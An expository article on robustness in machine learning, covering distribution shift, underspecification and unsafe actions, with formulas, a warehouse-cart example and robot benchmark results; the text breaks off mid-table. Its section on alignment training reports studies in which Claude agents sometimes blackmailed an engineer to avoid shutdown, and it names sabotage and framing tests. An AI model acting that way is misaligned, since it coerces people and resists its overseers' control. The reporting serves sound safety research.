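# Three requirements of robustness: handling distribution shift, underspecification and unsafe actions

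## Training, deployment and what it means to be robust

Robustness, in machine learning, is a trained system's ability to keep an important property, such as accuracy or safety, when its circumstances change. A training procedure adjusts the system until it does well on a set of examples or over many trials, whereas people write an ordinary program's rules by hand. Deployment is the use of the finished system for real work, often in a different place from where it was trained. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a system that graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during training. In a clinical field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

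*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) cites a European Commission expert group that requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness covers at least three different requirements. A system should work on data unlike its training data, its behaviour should not depend on choices that the training data leave open, and it should stay out of dangerous situations. All three requirements build on a few ideas about how engineers train and test learned systems.

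### Predictors and held-out tests

The simplest learned system is a predictor, a function f that takes an input x, perhaps a photograph, and returns an answer f(x), perhaps the name of the object in it. To train one, a builder needs examples with their right answers and a loss, a number for how bad a given answer is. The plainest loss for naming objects is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. What the builder would like to make small is the risk:

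R[f] = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here X is a random input, Y is its true answer, and E is the average over the whole distribution, meaning every possible input weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can compute the risk without the whole distribution, which nobody has. The builder instead computes the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the examples at hand. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the "generalization gap" as the risk minus the empirical risk.

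That gap can be very wide on the training examples themselves, since a flexible enough function can store the right answers and reproduce them. Builders therefore use a held-out test, in which they set part of the data aside before training and score the finished predictor on that part alone. They usually split the data into training data to fit the predictor, validation data to choose settings such as the size of each training step, and test data for the final estimate. The training pipeline is the whole procedure that produces a trained system, including its data, model design, settings and random choices.

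The method predates the term "machine learning benchmark". In 1959 two engineers at Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, designed a scanner and used it to collect 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Woody Bledsoe, who had devised one of the recognition methods they criticised, asked for the data. He trained on samples from 40 of the writers and tested on samples from the other 10, with an error rate of about 60%. This may have been the first split of this kind.

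When a model is tested on n fresh held-out examples, the likely error of the accuracy estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 held-out pictures correctly, its accuracy on all such pictures is very probably within half a percentage point of 95%. This statistical guarantee weakens if the builder reuses the same test set repeatedly and keeps whichever model scores best, because the models then depend on the test data. Popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

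The more important condition for robustness is that the test examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the predictor will receive in use. More test data make the estimate of performance more precise, but only for data like those in the test set. A test set of dry-weather photographs, however large, won't show how well a classifier performs in snow.

Whether test data are "the same kind" as training data depends on how the dataset was split. For example, MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since 1998. In the government data behind it, the training digits came from two thousand US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. A test on that split would have measured, among other things, how well a classifier trained on the employees' handwriting works on the students'. MNIST mixes the two groups in both its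 training and test sets, so a score on it measures performance on the same mix of handwriting that the classifier trained on, which is an easier and narrower test.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that model rankings mostly hold from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures fail to replicate even between similar datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images meant to resemble ImageNet only in size, and the main model designs of the period ranked in the same order on both. They trained each design from scratch on ImageNot, though, so the finding is about which designs learn well and leaves open how a model already trained on ImageNet would perform on ImageNot's images.

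Language models train on huge crawls of the internet, and an outside evaluator cannot tell which test questions, or close variants of them, were in the crawl. The evaluator can therefore only guess whether a test is held out at all.

### Decisions in sequence

Many learned systems act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. A hypothetical warehouse cart, for example, has to learn to drive to its charging dock. It trains in one building, where the dock is at the end of an aisle that runs past an open stairwell. During training, the floor is always dry and a green lamp always hangs over the dock.

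The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write it as a tuple of six parts, (S, A, R, P, ρ₀, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment, and for the cart it would include position, heading, speed and the condition of the floor.
- A is the set of actions: steer, speed up, brake.
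- R is the reward function, which attaches a number to each action in each state. Let the cart receive 100 for the action that brings it into the dock and 0 for everything else.
- P is the transition function. Given a state and an action, it supplies the probability of each possible next state, such as how far the cart rolls after braking.
- ρ₀ (rho-nought) is the distribution of starting states, here the places along the aisle from which the cart may set out.
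- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state can depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything in the past that bears on the future, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. If the designer had left speed out of the cart's state, the condition would fail, because the cart's position a second from now depends on its speed. The speed could then be found only by comparing the cart's present position with earlier ones.

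A policy, π, is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. In general it gives probabilities, with π(a|s) the chance of action a in state s. One step of the process, in which the system takes an action, collects a reward and arrives in a new state, is a transition, and a whole run of them is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

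With γ at 0.99, the cart's return is about 60 if it docks at step 50 and about 37 if it docks at step 100, so discounting favours the quicker route. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100 when γ is 0.99 and to infinity when γ is 1. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats endless tasks and therefore requires γ to be below 1, while Xu and colleagues' definition also permits 1.

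The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. Someone who knows P and R exactly can calculate the best policy if there are few enough states and actions to list. Otherwise the system has to find a good policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.

What robustness can mean here depends on what the system observes and on how its policy affects the data it receives. A Markov decision process assumes that the system observes the state itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a special case of a wider model in which the system receives only observations. Most real machines fit the wider model. The cart's camera, for example, does not measure how slippery a floor is. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting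 state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability for the action and by the transition probability. The policy therefore affects which states the system reaches. A small change in P, or in the policy, can lead the cart into parts of the building that it hardly visited before, whereas a photograph classifier's answer does not normally affect which photograph comes next.

A predictor can be treated as a one-step policy in which the input is the state, the answer is the action, and the reward is the negative of the loss. To run the equivalent of a held-out test on the trained cart, an engineer starts it from new positions drawn from ρ₀, in the same building with the same P, and averages the returns. A good average is evidence only about further runs under the same ρ₀ and P.

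### Robust in what respect, and against what

To call a system robust and stop there is to leave the claim unfinished. Freiesleben and Grote found no entry for the term in the indexes of three influential machine-learning textbooks, and they observe that researchers tend either to give it some narrow technical meaning or to leave it vague. On their account a claim of robustness has four parts. The target is the property that must hold, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration. The tolerance is how far the target may move before the claim fails. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every setting m in the domain,

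d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

where do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m, d measures how far the target has moved as a result, and α is the tolerance.

Suppose a classifier that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays scores 90% on images from the make of machine that supplied its training data, and 89%, 91% and 84% on three other makes. If the domain is all three other makes and the tolerance is two percentage points, the classifier's accuracy is not robust. The same classifier's accuracy would be robust if the tolerance were six points, or if the domain excluded the make that gave 84%. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less change in accuracy in a tool that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

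The formula must hold "for every setting", however unlikely. One bad make of X-ray machine disproves the claim, even if only one hospital in a thousand owns it. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty estimates, which weight each scenario by its probability and can look reassuring when the disastrous scenario is rare.

No useful system is robust over an unlimited domain. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) give a short proof using a task with yes-or-no answers. The inputs stay the same, but the probabilities of the two answers are swapped for each input, so that an input with a 90% chance of "yes" now has a 90% chance of "no". A predictor that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time, and every further improvement on the original task makes it worse on the reversed one by the same amount. A complete reversal like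 this is unlikely in a clinic or warehouse, but the proof shows that somebody has to choose which changes count, and that they need to know where the system will work to make that choice.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adapt the account for engineers. They fix the target as predictive performance and the modifier as the input data. They also count only losses, so changes within the domain must not push performance below the permitted level. This amendment is sensible because Freiesleben and Grote's formula measures the size of a change in performance but not its direction. Under a literal reading, a classifier whose accuracy rose by ten points on a new machine would fail their test.

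One measure that Ben Braiek and Khomh list is accuracy on the changed data divided by accuracy on the original data. The X-ray classifier's worst ratio is 84/90, or 0.93. A coin toss would score a perfect 1 because it does equally badly on both, so the ratio means little without the original accuracy. Both pairs of authors treat good performance on data like the training data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They consider it necessary because a model that does poorly on such data will most likely do poorly after a shift too.

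The target can be something other than accuracy. Freiesleben and Grote also allow anything in the training pipeline to be a modifier, not only the data, provided that it comes before the target. For example, an engineer can ask whether a system's behaviour would persist if the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a single training run, were changed. This breadth lets the word "robustness" cover all three requirements, although other authors use different categories. Xu and colleagues, for instance, list robustness to disturbances alongside safety and generalization.

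Handling distribution shift means performing acceptably when the situations in deployment differ from those in training. For the cart, the shift will be a wet floor, which puts it in states it never encountered in training, where it travels further under the same braking.

A system handles underspecification when the behaviour people care about does not depend on choices the training data left open. The green lamp is an example of underspecification. The lamp and the dock were always in the same place during training, so a policy that steers for the dock would get the same returns as one that steers for the lamp.

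Avoiding unsafe actions means never entering the unsafe region, a designated set of state-action pairs, or entering it no more than a stated limit allows. In the warehouse, that region is the stairwell and any move from the aisle that would take the cart over the edge.

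## Distribution shift: performing well on data unlike the training data

A predictor's training examples come from a joint distribution of inputs and answers, P(x, y). Distribution shift means that the examples in deployment come from a different distribution, Q(x, y). P and Q can differ in several ways, and what the builder can still rely on depends on how they differ.

### Changes in inputs, in labels and in the relation between them

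A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Here P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given an input, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input given its answer.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, an eye clinic may see older patients than the clinics that supplied the training data, but a given photograph still calls for the same diagnosis. If the training data include some examples of every kind of input the clinic will see, the builder can correct for the shift by weighting each training example by Q(x)/P(x), where P is the training distribution and Q is the deployment distribution. Inputs more common in deployment than in training then count for more. The ratio is undefined where P(x) is zero, so reweighting cannot make up for kinds of input missing from the training data, such as wet-floor runs when every training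 run was on a dry floor.

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a dark spot appears in 90% of photographs of diseased eyes and 10% of photographs of healthy ones, and half of the training patients have the disease. A patient with the spot then has a 90% chance of having the disease. In a screening programme where 5% of patients have the disease, the chance is only 32%, even though the spot is as common among diseased eyes and among healthy eyes as before. A builder who knows the new disease rate can recalculate this probability without new photographs.

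Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If a hospital adopts stricter criteria for a diagnosis, the correct label for the same photograph can change. New unlabelled photographs from that hospital would look just like the old ones, so detecting the change requires newly labelled examples.

These categories overlap. The screening example counts as label shift because the appearance of the disease stayed fixed, an assumption that the training data cannot confirm. Judged only by the fall in P(y|x) from 90% to 32%, it would count as concept shift.

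### Shift in a system that acts

For an agent, each part of the Markov decision process can change separately. If someone remounts the warehouse cart's camera lower, the observations change but the building does not. A wet floor changes the dynamics, P. If staff leave the cart in a different corridor overnight, the starting states, ρ₀, change. If the manager wants the cart to use another dock, the rewards, R, change, and the trained policy cannot respond unless its observations reflect the change, for example through an instruction.

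A policy's own actions can also cause a shift, even if the building stays the same. Suppose the cart learned by copying a human driver and makes a mistake on 1% of steps in the states the driver visited. It has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. After the first mistake, it may be in a part of the aisle where the driver never went, and the 1% figure no longer applies there. One mistake can therefore make the next more likely.

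A policy's performance can also depend on when a shift occurs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a stress test for robot policies, separates static shifts, which testers set before a run, from runtime shifts, which begin partway through. One policy succeeded in 57% of runs when testers moved the receiving container beforehand, but in only 29% when they moved it during the run. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with success rates of 6% for static shifts and 61% for runtime shifts. This may be partly because a camera that moves during a run leaves the earlier part undisturbed.

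### What counts as meeting the requirement

A predictor f handles shift over a set of distributions U, with tolerance α, if for every Q in U

R_Q[f] ≤ R_P[f] + α

where R_Q is the risk under Q and R_P is the risk under the training distribution. For a policy, the expected return in every environment of the set must be no more than α below the return in the training environment. Both definitions need a minimum for nominal performance, meaning performance under the conditions the system was trained for, or a coin toss would pass.

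The set U must be limited, because any good predictor will fail if the right answers are swapped for every input. Agents face a similar problem. If two buildings look identical to the cart's camera, but the dock is on the left in one and on the right in the other, a policy that turns left with probability p succeeds with probability p in the first building and 1 − p in the second. Its success rate in the worse of the two can therefore never exceed 50%, and more training cannot help unless some observation distinguishes the buildings. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* limits its shifts by preserving each task's objective and success criterion, and it excludes altered tasks that had become physically impossible.

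Whether a rare event involves distribution shift depends on how often it occurs in training and in deployment. Suppose the floor is wet in one training run out of 10,000. If wet floors are equally rare in deployment, there is no shift, and a cart that always crashes on them has an ordinary error that lowers its average success by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the new warehouse has wet floors in one run out of five, there is a shift, although no individual situation is new. Shift is a property of distributions, so it cannot be identified from a single input. A sample may also lack something that its distribution contains. At a rate of one wet floor per 10,000 runs, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 training runs include none.

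The second case is an input that an adversary has altered, for example by changing a photograph's pixels slightly until a classifier gives the wrong answer. Each altered photograph might have occurred naturally, but the adversary makes such photographs common, so the distribution has shifted. This case is distinctive because Q depends on f. The adversary looks for the particular system's mistakes, and a test set collected beforehand cannot measure how many there are to find. The adversary doesn't have to alter pixels. Xu and colleagues describe an attack in which the adversary controls the learner's opponent in a shared environment and trains it to behave in ways that mislead the learner, whose observations remain natural.

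### How much current robot policies lose

Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from tests of robot policies, and they cover both visual and physical shifts. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The best policies succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a common test made up of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm.

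*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time. The success rates below, in per cent, are for three of the ten models tested.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
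| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background texture | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

The fairly good scores on reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one of the four groups of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instructions had always asked for the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the soup. The model was insensitive to wording because it made little use of the instruction. *Colosseum V2* (2026) suggests the same may be true of ACT, a policy whose success rate changed by less than 1% under paraphrased instructions. In contrast, π0.5 does use its instructions. In two-armed tasks, it lost 64% of its successes when the instructions were paraphrased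 and 91% when they were replaced with random English words. A test for this kind of robustness therefore needs to include changes that should affect the robot's behavior as well as changes that should not.

Scores on the LIBERO-Plus tasks have since risen. The best existing model that Fei and colleagues tested averaged 69.6% across all 10,030 tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 80.0% without training on the altered tasks, compared with 96.8% on the original ones. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) reports 79.2% after training only on LIBERO demonstrations.

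Newer tests still find large losses. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies under 22 static and 20 runtime shifts. Every policy's success rate fell by an average of at least 25 percentage points under the static shifts and at least 16 under the runtime ones. Success rates under ordinary conditions were a poor guide to success rates under shift. FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of ordinary runs and π0.5 in 93.3%, but under static shifts FastWAM fell to 55.9% and π0.5 to 66.7%. Unlike the image classifiers whose rankings held on ImageNot, these policies were not trained on the new conditions.

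The severity of a shift can affect performance, as can its kind. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the policy GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 63% of runs with a slightly displaced camera, 46% at the middle setting and 29% at the most severe. Its success rate showed no similar decline as changes in brightness became more severe, at 62%, 66.5% and 61%.

Combined shifts are harder to interpret. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If each change independently removes a fraction of the successes, then s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀. Fei and colleagues consistently found joint success below that level. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 scored 70.0% under one change and 92.5% under another. The formula predicts about 69% for the pair, but π0.5 scored 12.5%. The other four policies tested on that pair scored between 9% and 13%. The test has eight tasks,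 so a shared score of about one in eight might mean that the combination left only one task doable, in which case the scores would reflect the combination more than the policies.

Simulated results may also differ from those on physical robots. *Colosseum V2* compared the two on five tasks, and the simulation captured the general trend across changes but did not predict the exact success rates. These figures also come from particular trained models, and another training seed might give different ones.

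### Varied training conditions

The most direct remedy is to train under many conditions. In domain randomisation, the builder lists the features of a simulator that may differ in reality, such as friction, lighting and camera position, and chooses a range for each. Every training run starts by drawing a setting ξ from these ranges, and training then seeks the policy with the highest average return over all the draws:

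max_π E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

where J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π under setting ξ. The method assumes that deployment conditions fall within the ranges, or close enough to them for the learned behaviour to carry over. It also assumes that one policy can cope with all of them. A cart that cannot see whether the floor is wet must either drive slowly everywhere or remember how far it slid the last time it braked, which requires a policy with memory. And because the objective is an average, a condition that comes up in one draw out of a thousand has little influence on the result.

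Fei and colleagues tested the approach by generating more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions and training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its average success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success under new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* later tested a model trained on the same varied data and a counterpart trained only on the original tasks. The two averaged 59.2% and 59.3% under static shifts. The model trained on varied data did slightly worse on observation changes, which include camera changes, scoring 45.0% against 49.7%. Its large gain on one set of camera changes did not carry over to a different set, even though both tests alter the same underlying tasks.

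*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tests the effect of varied training. It gives π0.5 extra training on eight tasks with ten demonstrations each, covering five families of shift, and tests it on tasks outside that training. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tests with an obstacle in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The average gain over the other four families was under nine points, and success with camera changes reached only 20.8%. Because the test used the same families of shift as the extra training, it measures whether practice with an obstacle in one task helps with an obstacle in another.

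Broad training data may help even when nobody designs it around particular shifts. *MESA* (2026) compares π0 with a model of equivalent design without π0's pretraining on robot data. On tasks like those both models had practised, π0 succeeded in 43.1% of runs and the other model in 30.7%. On tasks that combined several kinds of novelty, the rates were 27.5% and 17.7%. π0 therefore kept 64% of its success rate on the familiar tasks, somewhat more than the other model's 58%.

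More training without more variety can fail to improve a policy's performance under distribution shift. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy that did well on its training tasks had a success rate of zero on all five test tasks when two objects swapped places. A version with additional reinforcement learning did no better.

### Worst-case training

Averages can hide a bad condition, and worst-case training addresses this by optimising for the least favourable condition in a chosen set. For a predictor the objective is

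min_f max_{Q∈U} R_Q[f]

Training alternates between finding the distribution in U that gives the highest risk, with the predictor held fixed, and adjusting the predictor to lower that risk. The X-ray classifier discussed earlier averaged 88.5% over four makes of machine but scored only 84% on the worst. Another classifier that scored 88% on three makes and 87% on the last would have a lower average, but worst-case training would select it because its lowest score is higher.

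Against an adversary who can alter each input by a small amount δ, the inner step moves inside the average:

min_f E[max_{‖δ‖≤ε} loss(f(X + δ), Y)]

The limit ε is the largest change the builder plans for. A predictor trained to withstand small changes to pixels is not guaranteed to work on a rotated photograph, which may differ from the original at almost every pixel. The method assumes that U contains what will actually happen. A larger U protects against more cases but usually lowers nominal performance.

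Xu and colleagues write the corresponding problem for agents as a search for the policy with the best worst-case return. The uncertain element may be the state the agent observes, the action its motors carry out, the transition function or the reward function. When the transitions and rewards are uncertain, the result is a robust Markov decision process:

max_π min_{(P,R)∈F} E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

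where F is the uncertainty set, the collection of transition and reward functions that the builder considers possible.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a computer can work through the states one at a time, because the best action in each depends only on the immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow. This may not be possible with a general uncertainty set. Suppose a warehouse has one leak, at either the north or the south end of the aisle. The worst transitions at the north end depend on what the adversary has chosen for the south end, so the computer cannot solve for each end separately. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that the problem with general sets is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

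Researchers make the problem tractable by assuming a rectangular set, in which the possibilities for each state-action pair are independent of those for every other pair. The state-by-state calculation then works again, with a minimum added:

V(s) = max_a min_{(p,r)∈F(s,a)} [r + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′)]

V(s) is the worst-case value of state s, F(s,a) is the set of possible transition probabilities p and rewards r for action a in that state, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

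The assumption adds impossible combinations to the set. Suppose the cart always gets past a dry end of the aisle and gets past a wet end 80% of the time. If there is only one leak, the cart's worst-case chance of passing both ends is 80%. A rectangular set also includes the case where both ends leak, which lowers the worst case to 64%. If a detour succeeds 70% of the time, a planner using the rectangular set will choose the detour, even though the aisle is better wherever the single leak is.

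Several intermediate assumptions reduce this excess caution. One requires independence only between states, so the actions within a state can share a condition. Another lets a few common factors, such as humidity, influence transitions in many states at once. In distributionally robust versions, the builder specifies a set of probability distributions over environments and optimizes the policy for the worst of them. Xu and colleagues note that this tends to yield less conservative policies because it can use knowledge about which environments are likely.

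An older, cheaper relative is to penalise variable returns. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, replaced the expected return with

(1/β) log E[e^(βG)] ≈ E[G] + (β/2) Var[G]

where G is the return and a negative β makes the policy avoid risk. With β at −0.02, a policy whose return has mean 50 and variance 400 scores about 46, and one with mean 48 and variance 25 scores about 47.75, so the steadier policy wins. The method assumes that behaviour with variable results in training is also the behaviour that a shift will spoil. In a simulated grid that stood in for problems such as inventory control, it improved performance under shift without any loss on the training distribution. Rewarding the policy for keeping its choices random gave more robustness but worse nominal performance. When Enders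 and colleagues averaged the two scores, their method came out ahead as long as nominal performance had at least 37% of the weight.

### Relations that hold across environments

Invariance methods keep the training environments separate and look for relations that hold in all of them. Suppose the cart learned in two buildings. A green lamp correctly marks the dock 95% of the time in the first building and 80% in the second, while a metal plate on the dock is correct 85% of the time in both. Training on pooled data, with equal amounts from each building, favours the lamp, which is correct 87.5% of the time on average. An invariance method favours the plate because its relation to the dock is the same in both buildings. In a third building, where the lamp is correct only 10% of the time, the plate is still correct 85% of the time.

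One formal version, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation Φ of the input and a single final predictor w that is the best possible predictor from Φ in every training environment e:

min_{Φ,w} Σ_e R_e[w∘Φ], provided that w minimises R_e[w∘Φ] for every e

The condition rules out the lamp because the lamp deserves a different degree of trust in each of the two buildings. It would rule out nothing if the lamp had been right 95% of the time in both. The method therefore assumes that the misleading relations differ between training environments and that the useful relation still holds in deployment. The second assumption fails if the third building's plates are covered in dirt.

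Engineers can also build a stable relation into the hardware. A camera on a robot's wrist shows the object relative to the gripper, wherever the room camera is. In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of runs after the room camera was moved, compared with 16.8% without one. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, however, the version without the wrist camera did better under changes to the observations, succeeding in 67.6% of runs compared with 46.3% for the version with it. Some of those changes may have affected the wrist camera too, and a policy that relies on a stable view should perform much worse when that view changes.

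### Alignment training under shift

Language models face a version of the same problem when developers train them to behave well in a limited set of situations and hope that the behaviour will extend to others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied such a failure in Claude, Anthropic's language model. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' training in good conduct had consisted of chat, whereas the tests had them use tools and act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure largely to this difference.

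Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misconduct on these tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also had the assistant explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so a developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the problem nearly solved.

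Training examples less similar to the test worked better. In these "difficult advice" conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives considered advice, without using tools or taking any action itself. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this material lowered the test's misconduct rate as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts, and the resulting model had the best overall misconduct score in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its conduct, the misconduct rate was 19%. Variety also helped. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises sped up improvement on the agent tests, although the exercises never required the tools.

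This is probably because reasons apply in more situations than any particular refusal does. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their audits cover a finite set of failures.

Other results are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles also reduced misconduct, and that the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of similar document training tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not extend to realistic chat and agent tests. The two studies used different models, documents and later training. Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning itself targeted harmless behaviour, so it may have reinforced what the documents taught.

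Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a practitioner's general assessment and gives no success rate, but it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic.

Other evidence suggests that training fixes can carry over to new conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged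 fixes that suited only one. Researchers already knew how to measure these failures, so the result is weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought to test.

How a model generalises from training examples can depend on what it learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of the models' intended behaviour, then on examples of good conduct. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

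## Underspecification: when the training data leave the behaviour open

A training pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many systems that score equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Li and colleagues' training examples left open which values a model would acquire, much as the warehouse cart's training left open whether it would steer for the dock or the green lamp.

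### The near-optimal set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the condition through a set of predictors. The near-optimal set, F*, contains every predictor that the pipeline could return with about the same risk as the best one:

F* = {f the pipeline could return : R_P[f] ≤ R_P[best] + ε}

Here R_P is the risk under the training distribution and ε is a difference too small to matter. A held-out test estimates only R_P, so it cannot distinguish between the members of this set. The one the builder gets depends on details chosen for convenience, such as the training seed or step size.

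Statisticians call a set of near-optimal models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A large set is not a fault in itself, because two neural networks can have very different internal weights and still give the same answer to every input. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the size of the set is not directly related to how much its members disagree on individual predictions.

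What matters is whether the members differ in some behaviour b that people care about, such as accuracy in snow or the share of runs in which the cart heads for the lamp. A pipeline handles underspecification for that behaviour, with tolerance α, if

|b(f) − b(g)| ≤ α for every f and g in F*

As with distribution shift, the definition needs a minimum standard too, because the members could all agree on something bad.

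### One epidemic, several forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has only two unknown numbers. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible to a disease and I are infected. The transmission rate is β, and an infected person stays infectious for D days on average. The numbers change at the rates

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately.

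The height of the peak depends on the product R₀ = βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/R₀. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

The four epidemics below all grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, so early infections in each double every three and a half days.

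| β | D (days) | β − 1/D | R₀ | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 48% |

In a city of a million people, the two middle rows are the difference between about 153,000 and 300,000 people infected at once.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these equations, so their model had the correct form. They fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. Once the growth rate fits, further steps bring almost no improvement, so the final value of D depends on the initial guess. Changing that guess produced a wide variety of forecasts.

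More case counts from the same weeks would barely help determine β, but a separate study of how long patients remain infectious (D) would help, because β equals the growth rate plus 1/D. If the growth rate is 0.2 and D is 5, β must be 0.2 + 1/5 = 0.4.

### Models that differ only in their seed

Nobody can derive the near-optimal set of a large neural network algebraically, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it by retraining the model, each time changing a small arbitrary detail of the pipeline, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not.

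In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a bigger classifier. The BiT copies shared their initial training on a much larger image collection and differed only in random choices during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

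| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
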